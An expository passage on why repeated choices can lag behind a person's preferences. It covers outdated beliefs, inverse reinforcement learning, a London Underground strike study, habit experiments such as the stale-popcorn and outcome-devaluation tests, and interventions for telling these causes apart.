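Learning preferences from choices based on outdated beliefs requires one variable for the state of the world and another for what the person believes about it. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) illustrates this with a candy box that contains a pencil. A friend who has seen only the label guesses what is inside. In a modelling language called memo, the modeller can give the friend her own belief about the contents, and the model predicts that she will guess candy. A cut-down version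 of the language cannot do this. The closest model it allows gives the friend the observer's knowledge, so it predicts that she will guess a pencil. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes the same mistake when it assumes that people know what the researcher knows.

In the grocery case, the mistake can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose that one unit of utility is worth $10 a week to the woman, and that β is 1. Let q be how much more she would pay each week for B's service than for A's, and let d be how much more she believes B charges. Then

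ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (d − q) / 10.

She orders from A 90% of the time, so d − q is 22. If B now charges the same as A and she knows it, d is 0 and q is −22, so she likes A's service better. If she believes that B still charges $30 more, as it did last year, q is 8 and she likes B's service better. In that case, she would choose B about 69% of the time once she learned the true price. If she is unsure whether B charges $30 more or the same, q is positive whenever she gives the higher price a probability above 73%.

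An observer who considers these two preferences and two beliefs has four combinations to compare.

| Service she likes better | Her belief about B's price | Chance of ordering from A |
|---|---|---|
| B, by $8 | $30 more than A | 90% |
| B, by $8 | Same as A | 31% |
| A, by $22 | $30 more than A | 99% |
| A, by $22 | Same as A | 90% |

If all four seem equally likely at first, a single order from A raises the probability that she likes A better from 50% to 61%. But a year of orders, nine in ten of them from A, nearly rules out the two middle rows and leaves the other two equally likely, so the probability that she likes A better returns to 50%.

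Evidence about what she believes could break the tie. The observer could ask her what she thinks B charges, or infer it from what she has seen. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot watches a person move around a home, works out what the person believes about the objects there, and picks out those it should mention. The method assumes that the person notices everything in view. A shopping assistant might similarly check when the woman last looked at B's prices, though it couldn't be sure that she took them in.

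### A closed noodle shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied joint inference to people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Their model allows for false beliefs, which the walker corrects when she sees the truth, and for temptation. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the walker's sensitivity to delay, so she may set out for the Vegetarian Cafe and give in when she passes the Donut Store. A more self-aware walker expects this and takes a longer route to avoid the store. The program calculates how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, sensitivity to delay and random error explains the walk.

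In one case, the walker takes the longer route to the cafe and passes a Noodle Shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed, and settled for the cafe. Her route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but not if she knew it was closed, because then she would have walked the same way however much she liked them. A method that only counted meals would record a preference for the cafe whichever she believed.

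Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's to check whether they were reasonable. They asked 40 people to explain this walk and 31 others to explain one that ended at the Donut Store, without telling them what the walker knew. For each walk, people and the program agreed on the three most plausible explanations and rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information, and who had seen her choose the cafe before, considered temptation, or avoiding it, the best explanation.

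Another 50 people saw three walks, two ending at the Donut Store and one at the cafe. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker liked the cafe better, and 54% of the people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. But they clearly weren't just counting visits, or nearly all of them would have picked the Donut Store.

An inference that agrees with human judges can still be wrong, because the judges didn't know the walker's real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

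### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

People can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions. A driver who is used to weak brakes will press too hard in a new car, and an observer who assumes the driver understands the new brakes might conclude that she prefers sudden stops.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for learning such mistakes. In IRL, the value of action a in state s is

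Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of what follows, and γ (gamma) discounts the future. The average E depends on how likely each next state is. Standard methods use the true probabilities, whereas Reddy and colleagues use the ones the person has in mind.

One method is to watch a person do tasks whose goals are known, and look for beliefs that would make her actions close to the best available. Those beliefs are then kept fixed and used to infer what she wants in new tasks. One such task isn't enough to learn her beliefs, because if she is always trying to reach the same spot, her actions fit the belief that every button takes her straight there. That explanation fails when the target moves and she presses different buttons.

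The grocery equivalent would be to ask the woman to buy a fixed list of items for a charity as cheaply as possible. The goal is known, so if she orders from A, she probably believes that A is cheaper.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated people, who moved around a seven-by-seven grid with wrong beliefs about what each button did. Standard IRL failed to recover their rewards, but it succeeded when it used the beliefs the new method had learned. An alternative method that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. This fits more general results on the difficulty of inferring preferences and mistakes together.

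Twelve participants played Lunar Lander in a test of whether the learned beliefs could help real people. In this video game, the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The program looked for a version of the game's physics in which their moves would have made more sense, and found one that ran more slowly. It then worked out where each player expected a move to take the craft, and replaced that move with one that would take it there.

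Each participant played 45 games with help and 45 without. With help, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This shows that the assistance worked, but it is weaker evidence that the program had found the players' beliefs. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also help a player who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time. The program could also describe beliefs only in terms of seven physics settings, of which speed mattered most, so it could not have found many other kinds of mistake.

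The method assumes that a person's mistaken belief stays the same while the program records their choices. This assumption holds for an outdated belief until the person revises it.

### A strike on the London Underground

A strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of 5 and 6 February 2014, forcing thousands of commuters to try new routes. Every station was open again by the morning of 7 February. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel card records from 19 January to 15 February to find out what the commuters did afterwards.

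Commuters could easily have been wrong about the best route to work. The Underground map is a diagram, and distances on it have a correlation of only 0.22 with real distances. It also doesn't show how fast the trains are, though average speeds between stations range from 15 kilometres an hour on one line to 47 on another.

Larcom and colleagues followed 18,113 people who took the Underground every working morning and travelled on at least one strike day. They compared those whose journeys the strike disrupted with the rest. If everyone had already found their best route, both groups should have been equally likely to use their old route after the strike.

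Among people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, those the strike disrupted were more likely to make a different one on 14 February. The difference was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on how the researchers defined disruption.

Larcom and colleagues prefer the 5.4-point figure, which counts anyone who made a different journey during the strike as disrupted. But that group may include too many people who change their routes easily. Counting only people whose usual station closed, which was outside their control, gives 2.6 points. That estimate is probably too low, because the strike also closed stations where people in the comparison group changed trains. The true effect is therefore probably between one commuter in 40 and one in 20.

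The disruption had a larger effect on people whose journeys started where the map was more distorted, though the results for distortion at their destinations were mixed. There is also some evidence that people on slow lines were more likely to change. These patterns suggest that bad information was part of the problem, since a general dislike of change should not depend on how accurate the map is near someone's home.

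Rational inattention might explain this, if commuters suspected that there was a better route but didn't think it was worth looking for. On average, disrupted commuters saved about 20 seconds per trip, or 40 seconds a day. Using research on how commuting affects life satisfaction, Larcom and colleagues estimated that four years of this saving would have a present value of about £380. For search costs to be the explanation, trying a new route for one day would have to cost a commuter more than £380, which the researchers find implausible.

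Their value for time is high. At the average Londoner's take-home pay of about £15 an hour, the same saving would be worth about £160, which is still a lot to give up to avoid one day's experiment.

The argument assumes that people correctly estimate what they might gain from searching, but Larcom and colleagues suggest that commuters may be too pessimistic. The published version, *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017), concludes more cautiously that search costs alone are unlikely to explain the behaviour. Commuters may therefore keep a false belief about which route is best because they wrongly believe that checking is not worthwhile.

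Some of these commuters had probably never known the best route, so their choices were not lagging behind a change. But the study shows that people can make a choice every working day without correcting a false belief, because travelling on one route teaches them little about the others.

### Watching someone catch up

One commuter in the study had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike, this person started from Elverson Road instead, then alternated between the two stations for a while before settling on Elverson Road. An observer who saw only the final routine would have missed the comparison that led to it.

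Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulations to compare what an observer can infer from people who have settled on how to behave and people who are still learning. In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the results become completely random, a settled chooser knows that both actions are equally good, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. A learner doesn't know this yet, so an observer who can see which fruit she received can learn from what she does next. If she gets a banana and repeats the action, she probably likes bananas. If she tries the other action, she probably wanted an apple.

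In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, learners were more informative than settled choosers when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less informative when β was 10.

The observer initially gave each reward function a probability of 4%. When the observer treated a learner as a settled chooser, or a settled chooser as a learner, the right function's probability was still barely above 4% after 181 walks. Using a somewhat wrong model of how the person learned did much less harm. All the people were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether real people learn this way.

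If the woman with the grocery order tried B for a week and then went back to A, that would be much better evidence that she likes A than another year of orders from A, because she would know B's current prices. If she stayed with B, an outdated belief had probably been keeping her away.

The learning rule in these simulations can itself produce lag, even in a person who pays attention every time. The person's estimate of an action's value is the average of all her experiences with it, so after N experiences, the next one changes the estimate by

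(new experience − old estimate) / (N + 1).

Suppose A was worth 10 to the woman for 50 weeks and then fell to 4, while she correctly believes B is worth 6. After 10 weeks at the lower value, her estimate for A is still 9, and it takes 100 weeks to fall to 6. If B had changed instead, her estimate of it would not move until she tried it again.

### What successful learning reveals

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved results that don't depend on a particular learning rule. They assume only that the person learns successfully, and measure this by her regret, the total reward she has missed by not choosing the best action every time. If R*(a) is the true reward for action a, and she has made T choices, then

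regret = T × R*(best action) − Σ R*(aₜ).

She is a no-regret learner if her regret over T choices is at most f(T), where f(T)/T approaches zero as T grows. Despite the name, her total regret can keep growing, as long as her average regret per choice shrinks toward zero. If f(T) is √T, for example, her regret is at most 10 over 100 choices, or 0.1 per choice, and at most 100 over 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice.

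The observer sees what the person chooses but not how much reward she gets. He can still do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her last action is worth 1 to her and everything else is worth 0. An assistant that acted on this estimate would copy her last action. On the first round it has nothing to copy, so it guesses and loses at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. On every later round, it loses what she lost on the round before. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T), and its average loss also approaches zero. If there are several states, the assistant copies the last action she took in the current state, and its total loss is at most the number of states plus f(T).

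But the observer can't generally learn how strongly she prefers the best action. Suppose she always chooses A over B. Her regret is zero if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, but also if both are worth one half. The distance between these two reward functions is

√((1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)²) ≈ 0.71.

Whatever the observer estimates, he will be wrong by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases. More observations don't help, because she behaves the same way in both. This matters if an assistant has to decide whether keeping A is worth a $5 fee, since she may care a great deal about A or not at all.

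Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a person who follows the softmax rule and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. Because she still occasionally chooses worse options, an observer who knows β can infer the size of her preferences from how often she chooses each option. His average error approaches zero under fairly general conditions, but the bound on it is weaker when she rarely chooses one of the options, because he then has little evidence about that option.

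### People who never look again

These results apply to someone who is still adjusting to a change, but not to someone who never reconsiders. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the true reward stays fixed and that learning succeeds, and a lagging choice can violate either assumption.

Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 for 100 weeks, then the values swap for 50 weeks. The woman orders from A throughout. If we start counting when the values change, her regret rises by 1 every week, so her average regret never falls. An assistant that copies her still loses at most 1 more than she does, since that part of the proof holds for anyone, but both now make the wrong choice every week.

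If the reward can change, the definition of regret has to change too. Over all 150 weeks, always choosing A earns 100 and always choosing B earns 50. A is therefore the best single option, and the woman's regret is zero, although she has spent the last 50 weeks with the wrong service. Her loss appears only if we compare her with someone who chooses the best option each week and earns 150.

Some IRL methods can follow changing rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses one that tracks a reward which jumps from time to time. The method's updates don't shrink as data accumulate, so the influence of old observations fades. But the analysis assumes that the observed people or machines keep adjusting to the current reward. If the woman never learns that B has become cheaper, giving her old orders less weight doesn't help,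 because her new ones are the same.

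## Habit

The woman with the weekly grocery order may know that B is now cheaper, find switching easy and mean to try it, yet still open A's app on Sunday evening before she has thought about which service to use. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning a response that a familiar cue triggers because the person has responded to it the same way many times. The cue can be a place, a time of day or an action the person has just finished.

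A habit usually starts with a sensible choice. She first used A because it suited her, and repetition then linked Sunday evening to A's app in her memory. Once that link is strong, Sunday evening brings A to mind whether or not she still wants what A offers. This saves effort while A remains a good choice. But if her household changes while her Sunday evenings stay the same, her choice lags behind the change.

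Habit, unlike inattention, requires the person to do something. A subscription can renew automatically without any habit, and the Medicare members who stayed in badly fitting plans weren't repeating an action.

### Habit and habit-formed taste

Economists use the word "habit" for something else. In their models of habit formation, past consumption changes what a person enjoys. A common version is

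utility = u(cₜ − θcₜ₋₁),

where cₜ is what she consumes now, cₜ₋₁ is what she consumed before, and θ (theta) is the share of past consumption that she has come to take for granted.

Suppose θ is one half, u is the natural logarithm, and c is cups of coffee a day. If she drank four cups yesterday, a fourth cup today adds ln(4 − 2) − ln(3 − 2) = 0.69 to her utility. If she drank two yesterday, it adds ln(4 − 1) − ln(3 − 1) = 0.41. Drinking more yesterday makes her want the fourth cup more today, although she gets less total utility from the four cups (0.69 instead of 1.10).

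The heavy coffee drinker would choose the fourth cup even if she thought carefully, so her choice shows her current preference, and an assistant that suddenly halved her coffee would be taking away something she wants. The woman who opens A's app without thinking may not want A, and an assistant that opened B's app for her might be helping her. Repeated choices therefore partly reflect what a person really wants when they come from habit in the economists' sense, but are only weak evidence of it when they come from habit in the psychologists' sense.

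Slow changes in behaviour don't show which kind of habit caused them. *Habits as Adaptations* (Matysková, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) points out that popular macroeconomic models assume the habit formula to explain why consumption responds slowly. Modellers also disagree about whose past consumption matters. Some have used the whole population's, some the person's own, and some the person's own consumption of one type of good.

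Choices can also lag when a habit-formed taste is an unlikely cause. In *Deeper Habits*, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) asked people in a laboratory to buy or decline assets one at a time. Participants could change their minds without penalty and all the relevant information was available throughout, but their earlier choices still influenced their later ones. Models of habit formation could not explain this pattern. Khaw and Zorrilla think people relied on past choices to save mental effort.

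### A model with a habit trace

To model a psychological habit, we can give each option a trace h between 0 and 1, which records how often the person has recently chosen it when the cue was present. After each choice, the traces change as follows:

chosen option: h becomes h + α(1 − h),

other option: h becomes h − αh.

Here α (alpha) is the speed of learning. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* includes a model with this rule, in which habit alone drives choice. If v(a) is the value of option a to the person now, and w is the weight of habit, a model with both influences is

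P(a) ∝ exp(v(a) + w × h(a)).

The trace depends only on what she chose, not on how well it turned out. This follows the psychologist Edward Thorndike's old idea that people tend to repeat actions regardless of reward. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for it in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned them, and found that frequency alone strengthened the habit. But *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats whose individual actions looked habitual while the sequences those actions formed still depended on the reward, which suggests that habits are not always independent of reward.

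Suppose the woman has ordered from A for so long that h is 1 for A and 0 for B. If w is 3 and B is now better by 0.8, then

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = −0.8 + 3 × (1 − 0) = 2.2,

which gives her 90% rate of ordering from A. The habit has the same effect here as a switching cost of 3.

The two models differ once she tries B. If α is 0.1, one order from B changes the traces to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the chance that she goes back to A the following week is 83%. In the switching-cost model it would be about 2%, because the switching cost would then count against leaving B. If α were 1, the trace would reflect only her last choice and the two models would be the same.

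Suppose she places many small orders each week, so that the share going to A stays close to the probability that she chooses A. At the end of each week, the traces move a tenth of the way towards that week's shares. An observer who leaves out h estimates the utility gap from the orders alone.

| Weeks since B became better | Share of orders from A | Gap in favour of A that the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
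| 1 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 85% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 72% | 0.9 |
| 40 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 43% | −0.3 |
| 60 | 20% | −1.4 |

The true gap is −0.8 throughout. The observer has the sign wrong for 46 weeks, and if he pools the first half-year of orders, he gets a gap of about 1.6 in favour of A. His estimate is briefly correct around week 55, when the two traces are equal. After that, he exaggerates her preference for B because she is forming a new habit. He would also infer that her tastes changed gradually over the year, although they changed only once, at the start.

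The habit might never fade. If w is 4 instead of 3, the share of orders from A falls to about 94% and stays there, because she still orders from A often enough to keep the habit going. Real habits may also fade more slowly than this model assumes. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* describes a similar model in which habit strength falls more slowly than it grows, which fits how people in a field study rated their own habits.

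### Stale popcorn

Two experiments at a campus cinema tested whether people keep eating something they dislike out of habit. Psychologists gave people a free box of popcorn before they watched 15 minutes of film trailers. The popcorn in each box was either one hour or seven days old. The psychologists weighed each box before and after, and asked people how often they usually ate popcorn at the cinema.

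The first experiment had 98 people in the cinema and another 60 who watched music videos in a campus meeting room. The second had 89 people, all in the cinema. Each had to hold the box in one hand, so that about half ate with their usual hand and the rest with the other.

The table shows how much more or less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points. The estimates are for people with an average popcorn habit and for people one standard deviation below and above it.

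| Setting | Weak habit | Average habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Meeting room | −11 | −17 | −23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | −12 | −1 | +9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | −6 | −13 |

In the first experiment, people with a strong habit ate about 63% of the box in the cinema whether it was fresh or stale. The differences of −10 and +9 are small enough to be chance. These people rated stale popcorn as worse than fresh, as other people did, so an observer who measured only how much they ate in the cinema would wrongly conclude that they liked both about equally. They also ate less stale popcorn in the meeting room, where the usual cue was missing. Eating with the other hand, which left the cue in place but made the action less automatic, also seems to have made people respond to the taste.

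Hunger didn't explain the results. People with strong habits also didn't seem too absorbed in the trailers to notice the popcorn, because they remembered slightly less about the trailers than other people did.

The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. The key tests gave p-values of 0.043 and 0.029, and in the second experiment the effect was no longer significant once the psychologists allowed for how much people liked the popcorn. People also weren't randomly assigned a popcorn habit, so those who had one may have differed in other ways.

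The stale popcorn also wasn't very unpleasant. On a seven-point scale, people in the first experiment rated the fresh popcorn 3.6 on average and the stale popcorn 2.7. So the experiments show that a habit can outlast a mild drop in liking, but not that people would keep eating something disgusting.

### The outcome-devaluation test

The popcorn experiments are a version of a test that Adams and Dickinson developed for rats. In the usual version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses. The lever no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing it.

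After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, which suggests that they were pressing to get the food. After extensive training, they keep pressing, which researchers call a habit.

This result has been hard to reproduce in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had practised for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had practised for one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra practice, two of them using the same task. In another of the five, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or the other. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist.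 Students who had practised 33 times with each warning signal were no more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected side than those who had practised twice.

Two other groups, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of extra practice. But most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had practised, so both groups suggested that a single day of practice was enough to form a habit.

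### Did they still want the snack?

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away, so they could have been saving it for later. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, or kept pressing because they were bored.

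To test this, they replaced the snacks with money. Students pressed keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which increased their payment. After one or three days of practice, the students learned from a message that gold would now reduce their payment. Of the 107 students, 71 clearly cut back on pressing for gold, and most of the others cut back a little. Among those who had practised for three days, 77% clearly cut back, compared with 56% of those who had practised for one. More practice therefore seemed to make people more flexible, perhaps because they understood the task better.

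The students who adjusted least also tended to rate gold as less unpleasant after the message. The more people's ratings of the two rewards diverged, the more they tended to adjust, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two snack datasets. These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but not necessarily all of them.

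When inferring preferences, an observer who ignores habit will mistake a habitual choice for a preference, but one who expects habits everywhere may dismiss a real preference by wrongly assuming that the person no longer wants what they chose.

Another way to test for habit is to leave the reward as it is and change what earns it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) reports three experiments that did this. During practice, people earned coins in 60% of the seconds in which they pressed a key and in none of the others. In the test, they still earned coins in 60% of the seconds in which they pressed, but they now earned them in 90% of the seconds in which they didn't, so they did better by not pressing.

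In the first experiment, each of 50 people practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in 6. During practice, they pressed in about 90% of the available seconds for both responses. In the test, this fell to 38% for the well-practised response and 36% for the other. The other two experiments also showed no sign that extra practice made people less flexible.

### Why everyday habits may be stronger

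*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* defends the view that habits don't depend on goals, citing work in social and health psychology, neuroscience and animal learning. Outside the laboratory, people have often repeated an action for years in the same place while thinking about something else. Research on people who move house has found that they act out of habit, with little influence from their goals, only while their surroundings stay the same.

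Laboratory tests also tend to give people time to think and a clear reason to do so. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews a related kind of experiment, in which cues continued to trigger responses after a weak devaluation, but much less so after a strong one. This fits the idea that people can override a habit when it matters enough. The students who stopped pressing for gold may have had no habit, or they may have suppressed one to avoid losing money, and the results are consistent with either.

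Time pressure makes a habit harder to suppress. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) had people collect ice creams from passing vehicles, with 600 milliseconds to respond to each one during practice. People made more mistakes with ice creams that had become worthless than with those that had always been worthless. Longer practice made the responses feel more automatic, but it didn't make them less flexible, even under time pressure.

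*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a mechanism for such slips. In its model, a person's inclination towards each option builds up until one reaches a threshold, and she then acts. Her goals determine how fast each inclination grows, but the inclination towards a habitual option starts closer to the threshold. If the habit is strong, she may act before her goals have had much influence.

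Even critics of the laboratory tests accept that habits exist. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that researchers need methods that make it harder for people to think about their goals. An observer should therefore be most suspicious of quick, familiar choices with little at stake. Slow choices with a lot at stake are less likely to be habitual, though the Medicare evidence shows that people sometimes make no choice at all even when the stakes are high.

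### Habit as a way to save thinking

If people follow habits to save effort, they should rely on them more when the past is a good guide to the present. Matysková and colleagues tested this with 76 students in California. Each student saw pictures in pairs, one picture after the other. Every picture contained 100 red and blue dots, 51 of one colour and 49 of the other, and the student had to say which colour had more dots. Counting the dots took some effort. The answer buttons changed places at random, so repeating an answer was no easier physically.

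In some rounds, the majority colour in the second picture had nothing to do with the first. In others, the students knew it had a 75% or 90% chance of being the same. They only sometimes learned the correct answer to the first picture before seeing the second.

When the pictures were unrelated, students' first answers did not affect their second ones. When the pictures were related and students didn't learn the correct answer, saying "red" the first time made them more likely to say "red" again, whatever the second picture showed. The increase was 19 percentage points at a probability of 75% and 51 points at 90%. When students did learn the correct answer, their first answer had no effect, and the true colour of the first picture influenced their second answer instead, by 26 points at 75% and 50 points at 90%.

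The students therefore used the best available clue to avoid some of the counting, rather than simply repeating their earlier choices or whatever had worked. This fits the theory of rational inattention.

The researchers also expected people to rely less on the past when more money was at stake. The 90% rounds paid $7 for a correct answer and the 75% rounds paid $10, so the experiment can't separate the effects of money and probability. By chance, the majority colour never changed in the 90% rounds where students didn't learn the first answer. Repeating a correct answer was always right in those rounds, so they provide no direct evidence of lag.

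Two answers given in quick succession are also very different from something done every Sunday evening for years. Matysková and colleagues define habit as any influence of the past that remains after allowing for the current situation. That is broader than the psychologists' definition, and the students may have been making a deliberate guess.

But if everyday habits work similarly, w is not a fixed trait. An observer who measured it while the woman's circumstances were stable might overestimate how much she would rely on habit once she learned that they had become unpredictable. The economists' formula has the same weakness, because it builds a fixed effect of past consumption into the person's tastes.

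### Inferring rewards from two systems

Most IRL methods have no place for habit. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, comes close by dividing the decision-maker in two. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. Each has its own reward function, r₁ and r₂. If a* is the action that system 1 favours, the person chooses the action a that maximises

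r₂(a) − ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a)),

where ψ (psi) is how much effort it takes to resist system 1.

In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while the smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. Eating the donut takes no self-control, so its score is −1. Choosing the smoothie does take self-control, which subtracts ψ and makes its score 1 − ψ. She therefore picks the donut if ψ is greater than 2, although system 2 prefers the smoothie.

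Since r₁(a*) is the same whatever the dieter does, her choice depends only on r₂(a) + ψr₁(a). This has the same form as v(a) + w × h(a), with system 1's reward in place of the habit trace. An observer can learn only about the sum from a single immediate choice. Peysakhovich's method can separate the two parts because system 1 discounts future rewards more heavily than system 2 does. A donut several steps away has little effect on system 1, so her choices at that distance reveal more about system 2.

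He tested the method on simulated dieters walking around a grid with a donut in one place and a smoothie in another. They ate the donut if they started near it but took a detour around it if they started further away. Standard IRL inferred that they liked donuts, so an assistant using it might offer them one. The two-system method correctly attributed this preference to system 1 alone.

The method worked reliably only when the observer correctly assumed whether system 1 takes account of the dieter's future self-control. When he wrongly assumed that system 1 did, the method still ranked the preferences correctly, but when he wrongly assumed that it didn't, the method failed in the same way as standard IRL. Peysakhovich also gave the method the true discount rates, which an observer of real people wouldn't know.

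A more basic limitation of the method as a model of habit is that both reward functions are fixed. System 1's preference for the donut doesn't grow as she eats it or fade when she stops. The method could represent a fully formed habit at one moment, but not the changes over the 60 weeks in the table above. It also assumes that system 2's reward is what the person really wants, which may not hold, especially if she is glad to have the habit.

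### Adding history to the reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed SWIRL, a method for studying animals that move around freely. SWIRL assumes that an animal switches between a few hidden modes, each with its own reward function. A mouse, for example, might switch between seeking water and going home to rest. From recordings of the animal's movements, SWIRL estimates the reward function for each mode, when the animal switched modes, and how likely each switch was.

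History matters in two ways. The chance of changing mode depends on the current mode and on where the animal is. For example, a mouse that is still next to the water after drinking will probably look for something else, while one that has wandered away may be getting thirsty again. Within a mode, the reward depends on the last few places the animal has been as well as on what it does now:

reward = r(last L states, action).

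On one simulated and two real sets of animal recordings, SWIRL performed better than versions without this history.

That result shows that the past helps predict what animals do, but it doesn't explain why they do it. Because SWIRL puts history into the reward, it resembles the economists' version of habit. If a mouse took its usual path only because a familiar corner triggered the turn, SWIRL could still account for the behavior by assigning reward to the path. For simplicity, the method also leaves past actions out of the reward, although in psychologists' models repeating an action builds the habit.

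The hidden modes allow for changes in what the animal wants, but SWIRL has to infer those changes from behaviour. If the woman with the grocery order came to prefer B but kept ordering from A out of habit, a model of this kind would probably infer that she was still in the mode in which she wanted A.

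## Telling a lagging choice from a stable or changed taste

A switching cost, inattention, an outdated belief or a habit could each keep the woman with the weekly grocery order at A, or she might like A. An observer who wants to know her current preference needs to tell these five explanations apart.

### Five explanations of one number

After a week with A, she orders from A again 90% of the time. The softmax rule gives this rate if she likes A better by 2.2. In the other four cases, suppose that B is better by 1, so that she would choose B 73% of the time if she were attentive and informed and had no switching cost. A switching cost of 3.2 raises the rate for A to 90%, because −1 + 3.2 = 2.2. A fully formed habit with a weight of 3.2 has the same effect, as does a belief that B is worth 3.2 less than it really is, or an attention probability of 0.137.

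Now suppose A's vans break down and she has to order from B until they are running again. The table shows how likely she is to stay with B once she can choose freely.

| Explanation | Current preference | Orders from A again | Stays with B after one week there | Stays with B after ten weeks there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for A | A by 2.2 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Switching cost | B by 1 | 90% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
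| Inattention | B by 1 | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Outdated belief | B by 1 | 90% | 73% | 73% |
| Habit | B by 1 | 90% | 17% | 88% |

A week with B clearly separates a taste for A from a switching cost or inattention, but it hardly separates switching costs from inattention. Habit looks like taste after one week and can be told apart from it only after a longer stay, because the old habit takes time to fade (the table uses the same learning speed as before, 0.1). The figure for outdated belief assumes that she notices B's prices while she is there. If she doesn't, she stays 10% of the time, as she would if she liked A better. The figure for switching costs assumes that going back is as much trouble as leaving was. If A still has her old account and shopping list, the figure falls to 73%.

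The observer could also wait for her to try B of her own accord. Her visits to B should last just over a week on average if she likes A, about six months if she is inattentive, and more than a year if switching costs her 3.2.

But a visit she chose herself can mislead the observer if her tastes change. Suppose she has no inertia and always orders from whichever service she likes better that week, but her favourite has a 10% chance of changing each week. She then repeats her last choice 90% of the time, whether it was A or B. A softmax model would attribute this to a switching cost of 2.2 and no preference between the services. The observer could tell the difference from the breakdown, because it sends her to B when her favourite has probably not changed. Once the vans are running, she goes back to A if it is her favourite that week, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,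 whereas the softmax model would predict 10%.

### Three interventions

An observer who can change her circumstances could do better. One option is a forced choice with no default, in which both services close every account and each customer has to register again with one of them. The observer could also give her new information by sending her B's current prices, or change the setting by asking her to order at work on Wednesdays instead of at home on Sunday evenings. The table shows the chance that her next order goes to A.

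| Explanation | Forced choice, no default | New information | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Switching cost | 27% | 90% | 90% |
| Inattention | 27% | 27% | 90% |
| Outdated belief | 90% | 27% | 90% |
| Habit | 90% | 90% | 27% |

Every row in the table is different, so the three interventions together would identify the cause, provided that only one cause is present and each intervention does only what it is meant to do. The table is based on the assumptions that the message makes her think about switching as well as telling her the prices, that the registration form mentions no prices, and that she fills it in on a Sunday evening with her routine intact.

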